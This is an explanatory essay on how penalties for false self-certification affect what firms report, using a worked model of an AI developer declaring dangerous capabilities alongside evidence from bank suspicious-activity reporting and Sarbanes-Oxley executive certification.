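# How Penalties for Self-Certification Errors Affect What Firms Report, and What This Means for Dangerous AI Capabilities

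## How a penalty changes the decision to report

Self-certification is a regulated party's formal statement, to a regulator or the public, about whether it or its product meets some condition. Executives certify their companies' accounts, factories report their discharges, banks tell the authorities which transactions look suspicious, and developers of large AI models have begun to state what their models can do. Regulators rely on such statements because a firm usually knows more about its product than an inspector could find out at reasonable cost. The firm also has a financial stake in the answer, so legislators penalize wrong certificates. Both the size of the penalty and the act that triggers it affect what firms report.

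Suppose a statute requires a developer that is about to release a new AI model to declare whether the model has a dangerous capability, meaning the ability to give substantial help towards mass harm, such as building a weapon or running a major cyberattack, or to cause such harm autonomously. The developer's tests are inconclusive, so it has only a probability, p, that the capability exists, but the form only lets it tick "safe" or "dangerous". Ticking "safe" when the capability exists is a false negative, and ticking "dangerous" when it doesn't is a false positive. A legislature can punish these errors differently, and a penalty much heavier for one than for the other is an asymmetric penalty.

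### The reporting threshold

Suppose for now that the developer cares only about money and values a risk at its average cost. Write F for the penalty for a missed danger, and q for the chance that someone detects the missed danger and makes the penalty stick. Ticking "safe" then carries an expected penalty (the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it) of p·q·F. Ticking "dangerous" costs D, the bill for extra safeguards and a delayed release, whether or not the danger is real. It also exposes the developer to a false-alarm penalty G, which it pays only if the danger turns out not to exist, and that adds (1 − p)·G. So the developer reports when

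p·q·F > D + (1 − p)·G

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (D + G) / (q·F + G).

The right-hand side is the reporting threshold, the probability of danger above which the developer prefers to report. If q·F is no bigger than D, the threshold is 100% or more, and the developer won't report even a danger it is certain of.

Now some numbers. Let D be $20 million, q one half and G zero, and suppose that a report averts $400 million of harm if the danger is real. For society as a whole, spending $20 million is worthwhile once p times $400 million exceeds it, which happens at 5%. The developer's own threshold depends on F:

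| Penalty for a missed danger (F) | Expected penalty if the danger is real (q·F) | Developer's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $0.5 million | never reports |
| $100 million | $50 million | 40% |
| $800 million | $400 million | 5% |
| $8 billion | $4 billion | 0.5% |

The $800 million penalty that matches society's threshold equals the harm divided by the chance of punishment. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) derives the same rule for fines in general and traces it to Jeremy Bentham. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell, 1999) calls it the multiplier principle. Under this principle, if a violator faces a one-in-four chance of punishment, the penalty should be four times the harm.

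With F at $100 million, a developer that puts the probability of danger at 39% still ticks "safe". This saves the developer $20 million and leaves everyone else with an average loss of $156 million. It is an example of under-reporting, which means leaving out or playing down a danger that the firm has reason to believe exists. If the fine is $40 million or less, a developer that considers only money would never report. A $1 million fine, for example, is in effect a small fee for staying quiet.

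With an $8 billion penalty, the developer over-reports, meaning it reports dangers that are too unlikely to justify the report's cost to society. For example, a danger with a probability of 0.5% is real in about one in 200 cases, so averting one $400 million harm would take 200 reports at $20 million each, or $4 billion in total.

Economists use the broader term overdeterrence for sanctions so heavy that firms take more precaution, or give up more useful activity, than the harm avoided justifies. Justia's *The Efficiency of the Tort System as a Mechanism for Deterrence* gives the example of a firm that expects to pay two dollars in liability for every dollar of harm. The firm will spend up to two dollars to prevent one dollar of harm, and drug makers in that position may withdraw valuable medicines. The equivalent for an AI developer would be shelving a useful model over a one-in-200 worry.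 Firms can over-report without being overdeterred when reporting is almost no burden to them. A bank that files a form about a harmless customer loses little, and most of the work falls on the officials who have to read the forms.

A legislature worried about false alarms might punish them too. If G is $20 million and F stays at $800 million, the developer's threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. To bring it back to 5%, the legislature would have to raise F to $1.56 billion. So a fairly small penalty on false alarms can undo much of the effect of a very large penalty on missed dangers.

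General evidence on corporate fines suggests that legislatures set penalties too low more often than too high. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on American corporations averaged 33% of the harm those corporations caused, though the estimate leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

### What the assumptions hide

In the formula, p is an honest estimate that the developer already has. In practice, the developer chooses how hard to look, and outsiders can't easily check what it believed when it signed.

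It also assumes that a report prevents the harm. If safeguards would avert only half of the $400 million, society's threshold rises to 10% and the right F falls to $400 million, which makes the $800 million fine excessive. D is the developer's cost, which may differ from society's. A delay that loses customers to a rival hurts the developer much more than the public, while a delay that keeps a useful medical tool from patients may hurt the public more.

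The 5% threshold also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers an even chance of losing $800 million exactly as bad as losing $400 million for certain. A risk-averse developer would pay more than $400 million to avoid that gamble. If it would pay $600 million, its threshold drops from 5% to 3.3% or lower, because reporting replaces an uncertain large loss with a certain small one. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine tends to be lower for risk-averse people than for risk-neutral ones, partly because risk-averse people are easier to deter and partly because bearing risk itself makes them worse off.

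With personal criminal liability, the formula uses the signer's own costs instead of the company's. Suppose the executive who signs owns 1% of the company, so her share of D is $200,000, and she would give up $20 million to avoid a conviction. With q still at one half, she wants to report at anything above 2%, even if the company faces no fine. If she also has a $5 million bonus that depends on an on-time launch, her threshold rises to 52%. Polinsky and Shavell's argument for jailing employees is that a firm can only cut an employee's pay or dismiss her, which isn't enough for some misconduct. They also point out that imprisonment generally requires fault. A prosecutor therefore has to prove something about the signer's conduct or state of mind as well as the falsity of the certificate, which lowers q, possibly by a lot.

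### Missing a danger, admitting one, lying about one

So far the developer has paid F whenever its "safe" turned out wrong, whatever it believed at the time. Under such a penalty for missing a danger, the developer can't protect itself by being careful or sincere, only by ticking the other box. Craswell observes that where defendants can't be sure of escaping liability, every increase in the penalty strengthens the incentive, until it is too strong. The drop from 5% to 0.5% in the table shows this effect, which can lead to over-reporting. A familiar example is banks that flag too many transactions because they fear heavy fines for missing a suspicious one.

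Other rules make it expensive to admit a danger. The cost may be a fine for the problem the firm has just disclosed, or new duties, or evidence for somebody's lawsuit. Call it A, and let the developer pay it only if the danger is real. With G at zero the threshold becomes

p > D / (q·F − A).

If F is $800 million and A is $200 million, the threshold doubles to 10%. Once A reaches $380 million, the developer never reports. In this case the developer under-reports and also under-tests, which means it looks less hard for a danger because finding one would create duties or liability.

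A legislature can also choose to penalize false statements only when the maker knew they were false. The advantage of this knowledge standard is that a developer that reports what it believes faces no penalty if it turns out to be wrong. Craswell takes the point to its extreme, arguing that as long as people who comply are sure of paying nothing, the penalty could rise to infinity without overdeterring anyone.

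The guarantee has to be nearly perfect, though. Suppose a court reviewing a disaster sometimes mistakes an honest "safe" for a lie. With F at $8 billion, a 0.25% chance of that mistake creates an expected loss of $20 million, equal to D. If the chance is any higher, the developer ticks "dangerous" even for a model it thinks is almost certainly harmless. Polinsky and Shavell report a similar result for ordinary precautions. When courts measure care with some error, people often take more care than they should, to avoid being wrongly found to have taken too little.

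The gap is bigger when the developer is uncertain. A developer that sees a 30% chance of danger doesn't know that "safe" is false. If the form asks a yes-or-no question, a knowledge standard gives the developer little reason to spend $20 million on reporting, even though society would want a report at 5%. Raising the penalty for lying doesn't help, because the developer isn't lying. A form that asked for p would close some of the gap, but the developer could still keep p vague by not investigating. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the general problem with pollution. If the definition of fault covers whether a factory has installed a scrubber but not how well the factory cleans it, the factory has too little reason to clean it. Similarly, a rule against lying covers what the developer writes on the form but not how well it tested for danger.

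### The case for rare detection and very high fines

The formula contains only the product q·F, which suggests that the state could save money by lowering q and raising F. Inspectors, auditors and trials are expensive, while putting a bigger number in a statute costs almost nothing. The economist Gary Becker made this argument in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), which works out how the state should minimise the combined cost of offences, enforcement and punishment. If offenders are risk neutral, the state can cut the chance of conviction, raise the punishment in proportion, and leave the number of offences unchanged while spending less on catching people. At the extreme, the logic leads to a chance of conviction arbitrarily close to zero and an enormous punishment. For the AI developer, a q of 0.5% with an F of $80 billion gives the same 5% threshold as a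 q of 50% with an F of $800 million.

Becker didn't think the argument held everywhere. He noted a common view among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and showed that in his model this would mean that offenders like risk. A small chance of a huge fine does little to deter such offenders, so the state does better with a moderate fine and a moderate chance of punishment. He also allowed that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and cited eighteenth-century England, where many lesser offences carried the death penalty but it was seldom carried out. In the example, if raising F from $800 million to $8 billion makes courts a tenth as likely to impose it, q falls to 5% and the threshold returns to 5%. Polinsky and Shavell add that high sanctions can lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection.

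The other limit on F is what the firm owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, since that is all he can lose. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it expects to pay no more than $100 million.

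Under that ceiling, raising the fine above a firm's worth doesn't change its decision. A developer worth $100 million has a reporting threshold of 40% whether the law sets F at $100 million or $8 billion, and a start-up worth $30 million never reports. Even a wealthy developer's threshold is too high if the potential harm is large enough. If the harm is $400 billion instead of $400 million, society's threshold falls to 0.005%, and the matching fine is $800 billion. A developer worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, so its threshold is 0.4%, eighty times too high. The same statute can therefore lead a firm to over-report moderate dangers and under-report catastrophic ones.

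Shavell found a problem with each of the possible remedies. The state can require liability insurance, which works if insurers can see how careful a firm is and charge accordingly, but may make firms more careless if they can't. It can also require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that both requirements may undesirably exclude some parties with low assets. Criminal liability can deter people whom the threat of losing money does not deter enough, but it has a high social cost. Direct safety regulation is not limited by what a firm can pay, but it is only as good as the regulator's understanding of what safety requires.

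Penalizing firms before harm occurs partly solves the problem that they may be unable to pay. Polinsky and Shavell compare a penalty for harm with a penalty for the dangerous act. If a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage, the state can fine the owner $10 million after a rupture or $1 million for using the tank at all. The owner is far more likely to be able to pay $1 million. A penalty for a false certificate, discovered by audit before any harm occurs, is also a penalty for the act. But it requires auditors, an expense that Becker's approach was meant to avoid.

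### When the punished firm is also the informant

In Becker's model, the state finds offenders by spending on police and courts. Self-certification instead depends on the firm to supply the evidence, which weakens the case for rare detection more than juries or bankruptcy do. A firm that keeps quiet pays F with probability q, while one that comes forward is certain to pay whatever penalty the law sets for an admission.

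Polinsky and Shavell show that a reduced fine can still persuade violators to report themselves. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, silence costs $100 on average, so violators would do better to report themselves and pay $99, and deterrence would hardly weaken. A rule like this, which removes or reduces a penalty when a firm meets stated conditions such as prompt disclosure, is called a safe harbour. The percentage discount must exceed the chance of escaping detection, so the state has to offer a larger discount when it is less likely to detect the violation itself. If q is one half, the state must forgive more than half of F. If q is 0.5%, as in the cheap version of enforcement, it must forgive more than 99.5%, and the discount must be larger still to cover the developer's $20 million for safeguards and delay.

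Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, built a theory of corporate liability around this conflict. They studied crimes by employees. A company can monitor its staff, investigate and report what it finds, but if it is strictly liable for its employees' crimes, it may be paying for an investigation that leads to its own conviction. They concluded that high liability alone would not reliably lead firms to investigate and report, and proposed high penalties with a reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report.

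Even after the full reduction, a firm that has done everything asked of it under their scheme still owes the harm divided by the probability of detection, because a firm that could escape the penalty entirely by behaving reasonably would take on too much risky business. They examined two American arrangements of the time that rewarded firms for policing themselves: the federal sentencing guidelines for corporate defendants and the privileges that many states had granted to environmental audit reports. They judged that neither gave companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

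## Banks' reports of suspicious transactions

Banks in the United States must file a suspicious activity report when a customer's transactions look criminal. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that passes them on to investigators. The bank reports on its customer instead of on itself, but it faces much the same choice as the developer ticking "safe" or "dangerous", and regulators have about thirty years of experience with how banks make that choice.

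American banks have had to report suspicious transactions since 1996. Before that, they followed a mechanical rule, which still applies, to report every cash transaction above $10,000. Launderers knew the rule and split large deposits into smaller ones. The newer duty relies on the bank's judgment. Takáts notes in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006) that the authorities left the word "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers couldn't work around it and banks had to keep learning how laundering is done. The duty covers suspicious transactions above $5,000, according to Unger and van Waarden's *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (2009), which compares American and Dutch reporting.

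Banks are fined for failing to report suspicious transactions but not for reporting innocent customers. In 2004 and 2005, Riggs Bank paid $25 million for failing to file reports, Arab Bank paid $24 million and AmSouth Bank paid $50 million. Federal law also protects a bank from lawsuits by innocent customers it reports. One bank reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. FinCEN estimates that a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, so a false alarm does the bank little harm unless the customer finds out and leaves.

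Strictly speaking, regulators fine banks for poor detection procedures, not for each missed launderer. But as Takáts points out, they judge those procedures by whether the bank caught the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight. A bank worried about this can protect itself by reporting almost any transaction, which FinCEN calls defensive filing.

### How a larger fine can spoil the reports

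Takáts built the first formal model of this problem. It has one bank, one government and one transaction, which is laundering with probability α. If the bank spends m on monitoring, it sees a high (suspicious) or low signal, which is correct with probability δ. The bank can then file a report at a cost of c. A bank that hasn't monitored can't file, because the form requires details that only monitoring provides.

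Suppose α is 0.1, δ is 0.8, and m and c are both 1. Out of 1,000 transactions, 100 are laundering, and 80 of these give a high signal. Of the 900 honest ones, 180 also give a high signal. So the bank sees 260 high signals, 31% of which come from laundering, and 740 low signals, 2.7% of which come from laundering.

The government doesn't see the signal. It knows only whether a report arrived, and on that basis it chooses how hard to investigate. Investigation effort, I, is the probability of finding out the truth, and it costs k·I², so certainty is much more expensive than a quick look. A successful prosecution is worth ρh, where h is the harm from laundering and ρ is the portion that prosecution makes good. If a transaction has probability β of being laundering, the government gains β·ρh·I − k·I², which is largest at

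I = β·ρh / (2k).

With k at 20 and ρh at 120, this is three times β. When the bank files reports only on high signals, the government investigates reported transactions with 92% effort and unreported ones with 8%. It fines the bank F if it finds laundering in a transaction the bank didn't report.

The bank now compares the average cost per transaction of three policies. Write I₀ for the effort that goes into unreported transactions, here 0.081.

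- Ignoring the whole business costs α·I₀·F, or 0.0081·F.
- Monitoring and filing on high signals costs m, plus c for 26% of transactions, plus fines for the launderers who gave a low signal. That is 1.26 + 0.0016·F.
- Monitoring and filing on everything costs m + c, or 2, and removes any risk of a fine.

Selective filing beats ignoring the problem once the fine reaches

F* = (P(high)·c + m) / (α·δ·I₀)

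and it beats filing on everything as long as the fine stays below

F** = P(low)·c / (α·(1 − δ)·I₀).

P(high) and P(low) are the probabilities of a high and a low signal, 0.26 and 0.74. In the example, F* is about 194 and F** is about 456, and the bank does what the government wants when the fine is between them. Above 456, even a 2.7% chance that the customer is a launderer makes it more expensive for the bank to stay silent than to file a report. This is the same reporting threshold as in the developer's case, except that the cost of filing a report replaces the $20 million cost of safeguards and delay.

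Once the bank files on everything, the government can no longer use its reports to tell likely launderers from other customers. It returns to its starting estimate that each transaction has a 10% chance of being laundering, and investigates each with 30% effort. It then catches 30% of launderers, down from 75% when it caught 92% of those with high signals and 8% of those with low ones.

| Fine | What the bank does | Share of laundering prosecuted | Net benefit per transaction |
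| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to about 52 | doesn't monitor, files nothing | 30% | 1.8 |
| 194 to 456 | monitors, files on high signals | 75% | 3.3 |
| above 456 | monitors, files on everything | 30% | −0.2 |

The net benefit is the value of the prosecutions minus what the bank and the government spend. Reporting every transaction leads to exactly as many prosecutions as reporting none, but the monitoring and the forms cost money. With these numbers, the country would be slightly better off with no enforcement.

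When the fine is between 52 and 194, there is no stable outcome in which the bank and the government each stick to a single policy. If the bank doesn't monitor, the government investigates unreported transactions with 30% effort, which is enough to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. But if the bank monitors and files reports, the government cuts its effort on unreported transactions to 8%, and the bank would then rather risk the fine than monitor.

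### Lower fines and a fee per report

Takáts argues that excessive fines on banks don't deter crime, because banks are honest informants, and only distort what banks tell the government. Becker's case for enormous fines and rare detection doesn't apply to them, he argues, because it assumes that the person paying the fine is the criminal. He therefore recommends reducing fines to the range where banks file reports selectively. He also proposes a safe harbour, under which supervisors would promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period.

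He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government that thinks laundering is more harmful investigates harder, which raises the bank's expected penalty even if the fine stays the same. Suppose ρh rises from 100 to 120 after a terrorist attack. At 100, fines between 233 and 548 work, so a fine of 500 gives the right result. At 120, the range is 194 to 456, so the same fine makes the bank report every transaction. By this argument, Congress made a mistake when it toughened the penalties in the Patriot Act of 2001.

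He also argues that a government unsure of the right fine should err on the low side, because banks that report nothing at least don't waste money on filing reports. This holds in the model, where the government catches 30% of launderers without the banks' help. It's less convincing for a real banking system, where investigators could look into far fewer than 30% of all transfers.

He also recommends charging banks a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative and that loss doesn't fall on the bank that files it. A fee can also help when no fine would work by itself. Suppose software cuts the cost of filing from 1 to 0.2 while monitoring still costs 1. The bank then monitors only if the fine is at least 162, but once it monitors, it files on everything if the fine is above 91, so no fine makes it both monitor and report selectively. A fee of 0.8 per report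 brings the bank's cost of filing back to 1 and restores the range of workable fines, 194 to 456. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make each report cost something, not to raise revenue.

This part of the argument has become stronger over time, because filing gets cheaper as banks automate it. The fee would be politically difficult, though, because a minister would have to justify charging banks for reporting suspected terrorists.

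The model also depends on banks reporting only that a transaction is suspicious, not how suspicious it is. If banks could report their degree of suspicion, and had reason to be truthful, investigators could leave the weakest reports until last. Takáts assumes that a short form can't convey all that a bank knows about a customer, and that nobody can reconstruct the bank's judgment later to check it. How far these assumptions hold in practice matters a great deal for the evidence from Italy.

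### What happened in the United States

US data up to 2004 appear to fit the model's predictions. Total fines and restitution for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. In 2002, FinCEN began to fine firms for neglecting suspicious-transaction reports, and its fines rose from $0.1 million that year to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly flat.

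In 2005 FinCEN wrote that financial institutions seemed increasingly convinced that they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. It warned that law enforcement would suffer if this continued.

Takáts claims only that these figures are consistent with his model, and they don't support a stronger claim. They cover one country for less than a decade, with no comparison group of banks that faced lower fines. Prosecutions also began to fall in 1999, three years before FinCEN imposed its first fine for neglected reports. Broader sanctions were already rising by then, but other changes could also have contributed to the fall. The reporting system was only three years old in 1999, and investigators had new priorities after September 2001.

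The prosecution figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they would omit a case in which a bank's report helped to convict a drug trafficker of trafficking. Estimates of how much criminals launder are also too rough to rule out a fall in laundering. The best evidence for defensive filing in this period is FinCEN's testimony about what banks were doing, but it is little help in judging how much of that filing the fines caused.

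### Inspections in Italy

A better test would compare banks that came under pressure with similar banks that didn't. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) does this with confidential data from the Bank of Italy and Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports. The study followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to disciplinary action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

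They mainly used a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in a bank's filings after its inspection and subtracts the change at uninspected banks over the same period. They weighted the comparison banks to resemble the inspected ones in size, region, type and past reporting. In their preferred estimate, an inspected bank filed about 3.6 more reports a quarter, an increase of 18%. Its chance of filing at least one report in a quarter rose by about eight percentage points.

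The intelligence unit grades each report for risk from 0 to 5. Inspected banks filed about 1.6 more reports a quarter that the unit graded 0 to 2, and 1.7 more that it graded 3 to 5. The share of reports with high grades didn't change by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that the banks weren't just protecting themselves, because reports filed for that reason should mostly get low grades.

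Banks also grade their own reports. After an inspection, the number of reports a bank graded as high-risk rose by 17%, while the number it graded as low-risk rose by 7%. Banks may have become better at finding serious cases, or they may have wanted to look as though they had. Gara and colleagues leave both explanations open because the intelligence unit saw no such shift.

Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that ended in disciplinary action. Banks that were disciplined filed about four more reports a quarter, on top of any effect of the inspection itself, which was small and not statistically significant. So banks did respond to the threat of sanctions. The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), adds data on what investigators did with the reports. The increase included reports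 that were useful to investigators, and the paper offers some suggestive evidence that banks became better at screening as well as more willing to file.

Inspectors don't choose banks at random. If they picked banks whose reporting was about to improve anyway, the estimated effect of inspections would wrongly include that improvement. The researchers found that filings at inspected and other banks had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

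Gara and colleagues present the result as evidence against the crying-wolf effect. It does show that more pressure need not make reports worse, but the model predicts the same result when fines start out low, because banks that move from ignoring the problem to filing selectively produce more reports and more prosecutions. Half of the bank-quarters in the Italian data had two reports or fewer, so most of these banks were far from filing on everything. The study also combines reprimands with fines and doesn't show what would happen if the fines were ten times as large. Italian reports also include a grade from the bank, so they contain more information than the simple yes that the model assumes.

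### When Italian banks lowered the bar

A few years earlier, in 2009, Italy moved from fixed reporting criteria to a risk-based system, in which banks judge for themselves what is suspicious. The reform was meant to reduce useless reports. In *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied annual figures for Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012 (412 observations). They conclude that banks began to file on weaker evidence, and suggest that this was because the law punished banks severely for missing launderers but did not punish them for false alarms.

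The number of reports grew faster than the volume of banking, and for a while the intelligence unit couldn't keep up. It analysed 8% fewer reports than it received in 2008 and 37% fewer in 2011. Dismissals rose from 7.5% of analysed reports in 2008 to 21% in 2009. By 2012 the gap between reports received and analysed had narrowed to 7.5%, and the dismissal rate had fallen to 5.4%, lower than before the reform. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the recovery to the unit's new computer system. The unit also increased its staff from 97 to 121.

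The regressions add less evidence than these counts. The researchers had no direct measure of how much evidence a bank required before filing, so they built one from the number of reports relative to the number of underlying crimes. They then related it to the number of reports relative to banking activity. Both measures include the number of reports, so a strong link between them is unsurprising. The researchers also related their measure of required evidence to the rate of laundering. Their argument implies a negative coefficient, but the published table shows a positive one. They acknowledge that the regressions don't show cause and effect.

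They also conclude from their theoretical model that banks missed fewer launderers, but nobody observed those cases. In the model, lowering the threshold for reporting leads to more false alarms and fewer missed launderers. That's plausible, and it would be a benefit to weigh against the wasted work. Some over-reporting can also be worthwhile in their model because it discourages laundering. Takáts assumes there is no such deterrence, which makes extra reports look worse.

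Together, the two Italian studies suggest that over-reporting did harm by overloading the people who read the reports. With better software and more staff, the unit could handle more reports, and the inspections of 2012 and 2013 added useful ones without overwhelming it. A regulator without those resources would have had a backlog.

### Low fines in the Netherlands

If heavy fines cause defensive filing, a country with light fines should have less of it. Unger and van Waarden compared the United States with the Netherlands, which moved to a risk-based system in 2005. A Dutch firm could be penalized at most €150,000 for failing to report. Between 2002 and 2007, the authorities passed 371 such cases to prosecutors, who settled three quarters of them with fines between €175 and €11,250. A large American bank in the same period risked penalties of tens of millions of dollars.

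Dutch firms other than money-transfer businesses filed 50,631 reports in 2005 and 25,093 in 2007, a drop from about 3,100 to 1,500 per million inhabitants. Reports from American deposit-taking institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007, or about 2,150 per million inhabitants. Dutch banks also seem to have chosen their cases well, since the Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of their 5,900 reports in 2007 to be suspicious, compared with 22% of those from money-transfer businesses.

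Convictions rose while filings fell. Dutch courts convicted 113 people of money laundering in 2004 and 427 in 2007. Unger and van Waarden put the average for 2002 to 2007 at 15 convictions a year per million inhabitants, five times the American rate of about 3. But their total of 1,200 convictions over those six years implies a yearly rate of about 12 per million, which is about four times the American rate.

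Takáts would expect this outcome from lower fines, but several other things could explain it. When the Dutch changed the system, they also raised the threshold above which banks had to report certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, and this alone would have cut filings. The decline also disappears if money-transfer businesses are included. These businesses filed 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007, and the overall total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040, largely because Western Union and MoneyGram became required to report.

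The rise in convictions has other explanations. Laundering became a separate offence in the Dutch penal code only in 2001, so convictions started from a low base. The Dutch intelligence unit could also check each report against police files, tax records, social security data and bank accounts, which would improve its results whatever the banks sent. Unger and van Waarden acknowledge that many other countries wouldn't accept the resulting loss of privacy.

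The paper's explanation covers more than the size of the fines. American businesses face aggressive regulators, frequent lawsuits and unpredictable courts, so they learn to be cautious in everything they do. Dutch officials developed the reporting criteria with the banking association and preferred advising banks to punishing them. If this explanation is right, cutting one fine in the United States might change little, because banks would still expect harsh treatment from elsewhere in the legal system. The paper also expresses doubt that American politics would allow the cut. With two countries and this many differences between them, the data can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the legal culture.

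### American filing since then

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 fiscal year. That total includes reports from casinos, money transmitters and other businesses as well as banks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 649,000 that deposit-taking institutions filed in 2007. A rising total doesn't prove that banks file defensively either, because more fraud would also produce more reports. Grading every report, as the Italian unit does, would show whether the extra filings are useful.

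In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published answers to common questions about the reports. A bank doesn't have to file merely because a transaction comes close to $10,000. After filing on a customer, it doesn't have to conduct a separate review of whether the suspicious activity has continued. If it decides not to file, it doesn't have to write down why.

Whether a bank must write down its reasons for not filing may matter more than it seems to. Suppose that in the earlier example the bank writes a memo each time it decides not to file, and that a memo costs half as much as a report. Getting the bank to monitor and file selectively then requires a fine of at least 251, but above 228 the bank prefers to file on everything, so no fine works. Without the memo, any fine between 194 and 456 works. The October answers, which FinCEN followed with a proposed rule in April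 2026, thus make it cheaper for a bank not to report a customer it considers harmless, without reducing the fine if that customer turns out to be a launderer.

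## Executives who certify company accounts

The chief executive and finance chief of an American public company have to certify facts about their own company, whereas banks report on their customers. These executives can go to prison for a false certificate. Congress created this duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Top executives in such cases tended to claim they hadn't known what was in the accounts, and the certificates make that claim harder to believe.

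### What the executives sign

The two officers sign two certificates with each annual and quarterly report. In the first, required by section 302 of the Act (Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 7241*), each officer certifies that he or she has reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. The officers also certify that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls. Section 302 has no penalty of its own, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce it with civil fines and ask a court to bar people from running public companies.

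Section 906, which is part of the criminal code, requires the same officers to certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350* lists two tiers of penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. An officer who does so "willfully" faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years.

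Both tiers require knowledge, so an officer who signs a false report in good faith commits neither offence. Section 906 doesn't define "willfully", but in American criminal law the word usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A prosecutor seeking the 20-year penalty would therefore have to prove that the officer knew both that the report was defective and that signing it was illegal. The two tiers differ little, because few executives could claim they thought it was legal to certify accounts they knew were false.

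Section 404 requires management to state every year whether the company's internal controls are effective. These controls are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that one employee approves a payment and another records it. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*, larger companies must also have an independent auditor attest to management's assessment. The worst kind of defect, a material weakness, creates a reasonable possibility that a significant error will get into the accounts without anyone catching it in time. A company with even one material weakness can't call its controls effective. Management therefore chooses between two boxes, like the AI developer in the earlier example, and choosing "effective" when a material weakness exists is a missed danger.

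### More cautious accounts

Company accounts depend on judgments, such as whether a customer who owes $10 million will pay. If the finance chief records a loss and the customer then pays, this year's profit looks too low and next year's too high, and few people complain. If she doesn't record it and the customer defaults, the company has overstated its profit. It may have to issue a restatement, a public correction of its published accounts, and shareholders may sue. Because of this asymmetric penalty, she should record losses at lower probabilities than she would if both errors were penalized equally, a practice accountants call conservatism.

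*Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) looked for this effect by comparing American companies' accounts before and after certification began. One of its measures, discretionary accruals, was lower after the Act. Accruals are the part of profit that isn't yet cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for, and researchers call them discretionary when the company's sales and assets don't explain them. High discretionary accruals suggest that managers have been generous in estimating profit.

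The other measure, which the accounting researcher Sudipta Basu published in 1997, uses a company's share price as a guide to whether its news was good or bad. It fits the equation

E = a + b·R + c·N + d·N·R

where E is the year's earnings as a fraction of the share price, R is the return on the shares, and N is 1 if the return was negative and 0 otherwise. Good news feeds into the same year's earnings at rate b, and bad news at rate b + d. Suppose b is 0.05 and d is 0.25. Leaving c aside, a 20% rise in the share price then goes with extra earnings of 1% of the share price, and a 20% fall goes with a reduction of 6%. The larger d is, the more conservative the accounts. Lobo and Zhou found that companies recorded losses more quickly than gains after the Act. They concluded that the Act and the certificates may have made managers more conservative.

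It is uncertain whether certification made accounts more cautious, because the Act applied to all public companies and left no similar group of uncertified American companies for comparison. In 2002, share prices were also falling, Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen was collapsing, and Congress was setting up a new regulator for auditors. Auditors who had watched Andersen fail would probably have insisted on more cautious accounts even if no executive had to certify them. Basu's measure can also show a change in conservatism when none occurred.

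Even if accounts became more conservative, they may not have become more honest. Zhou (2008), in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, pointed out that conservative reports are consistent with more earnings manipulation. A company can exaggerate its losses in a bad year and release the excess as profit later.

Managers also appear to have changed their methods. *Real and accrual-based earnings management in the pre- and post-Sarbanes-Oxley periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987 until the Act and then fell significantly, while "real" earnings management declined before the Act and rose after it. Real earnings management means changing the business itself to reach a profit target, for example by postponing research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. This may damage the company, but the accounts describe it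 accurately, so the certificate is true. These managers may have complied with the part of the rule that outsiders could check, like the factory owner who installs a scrubber and never cleans it.

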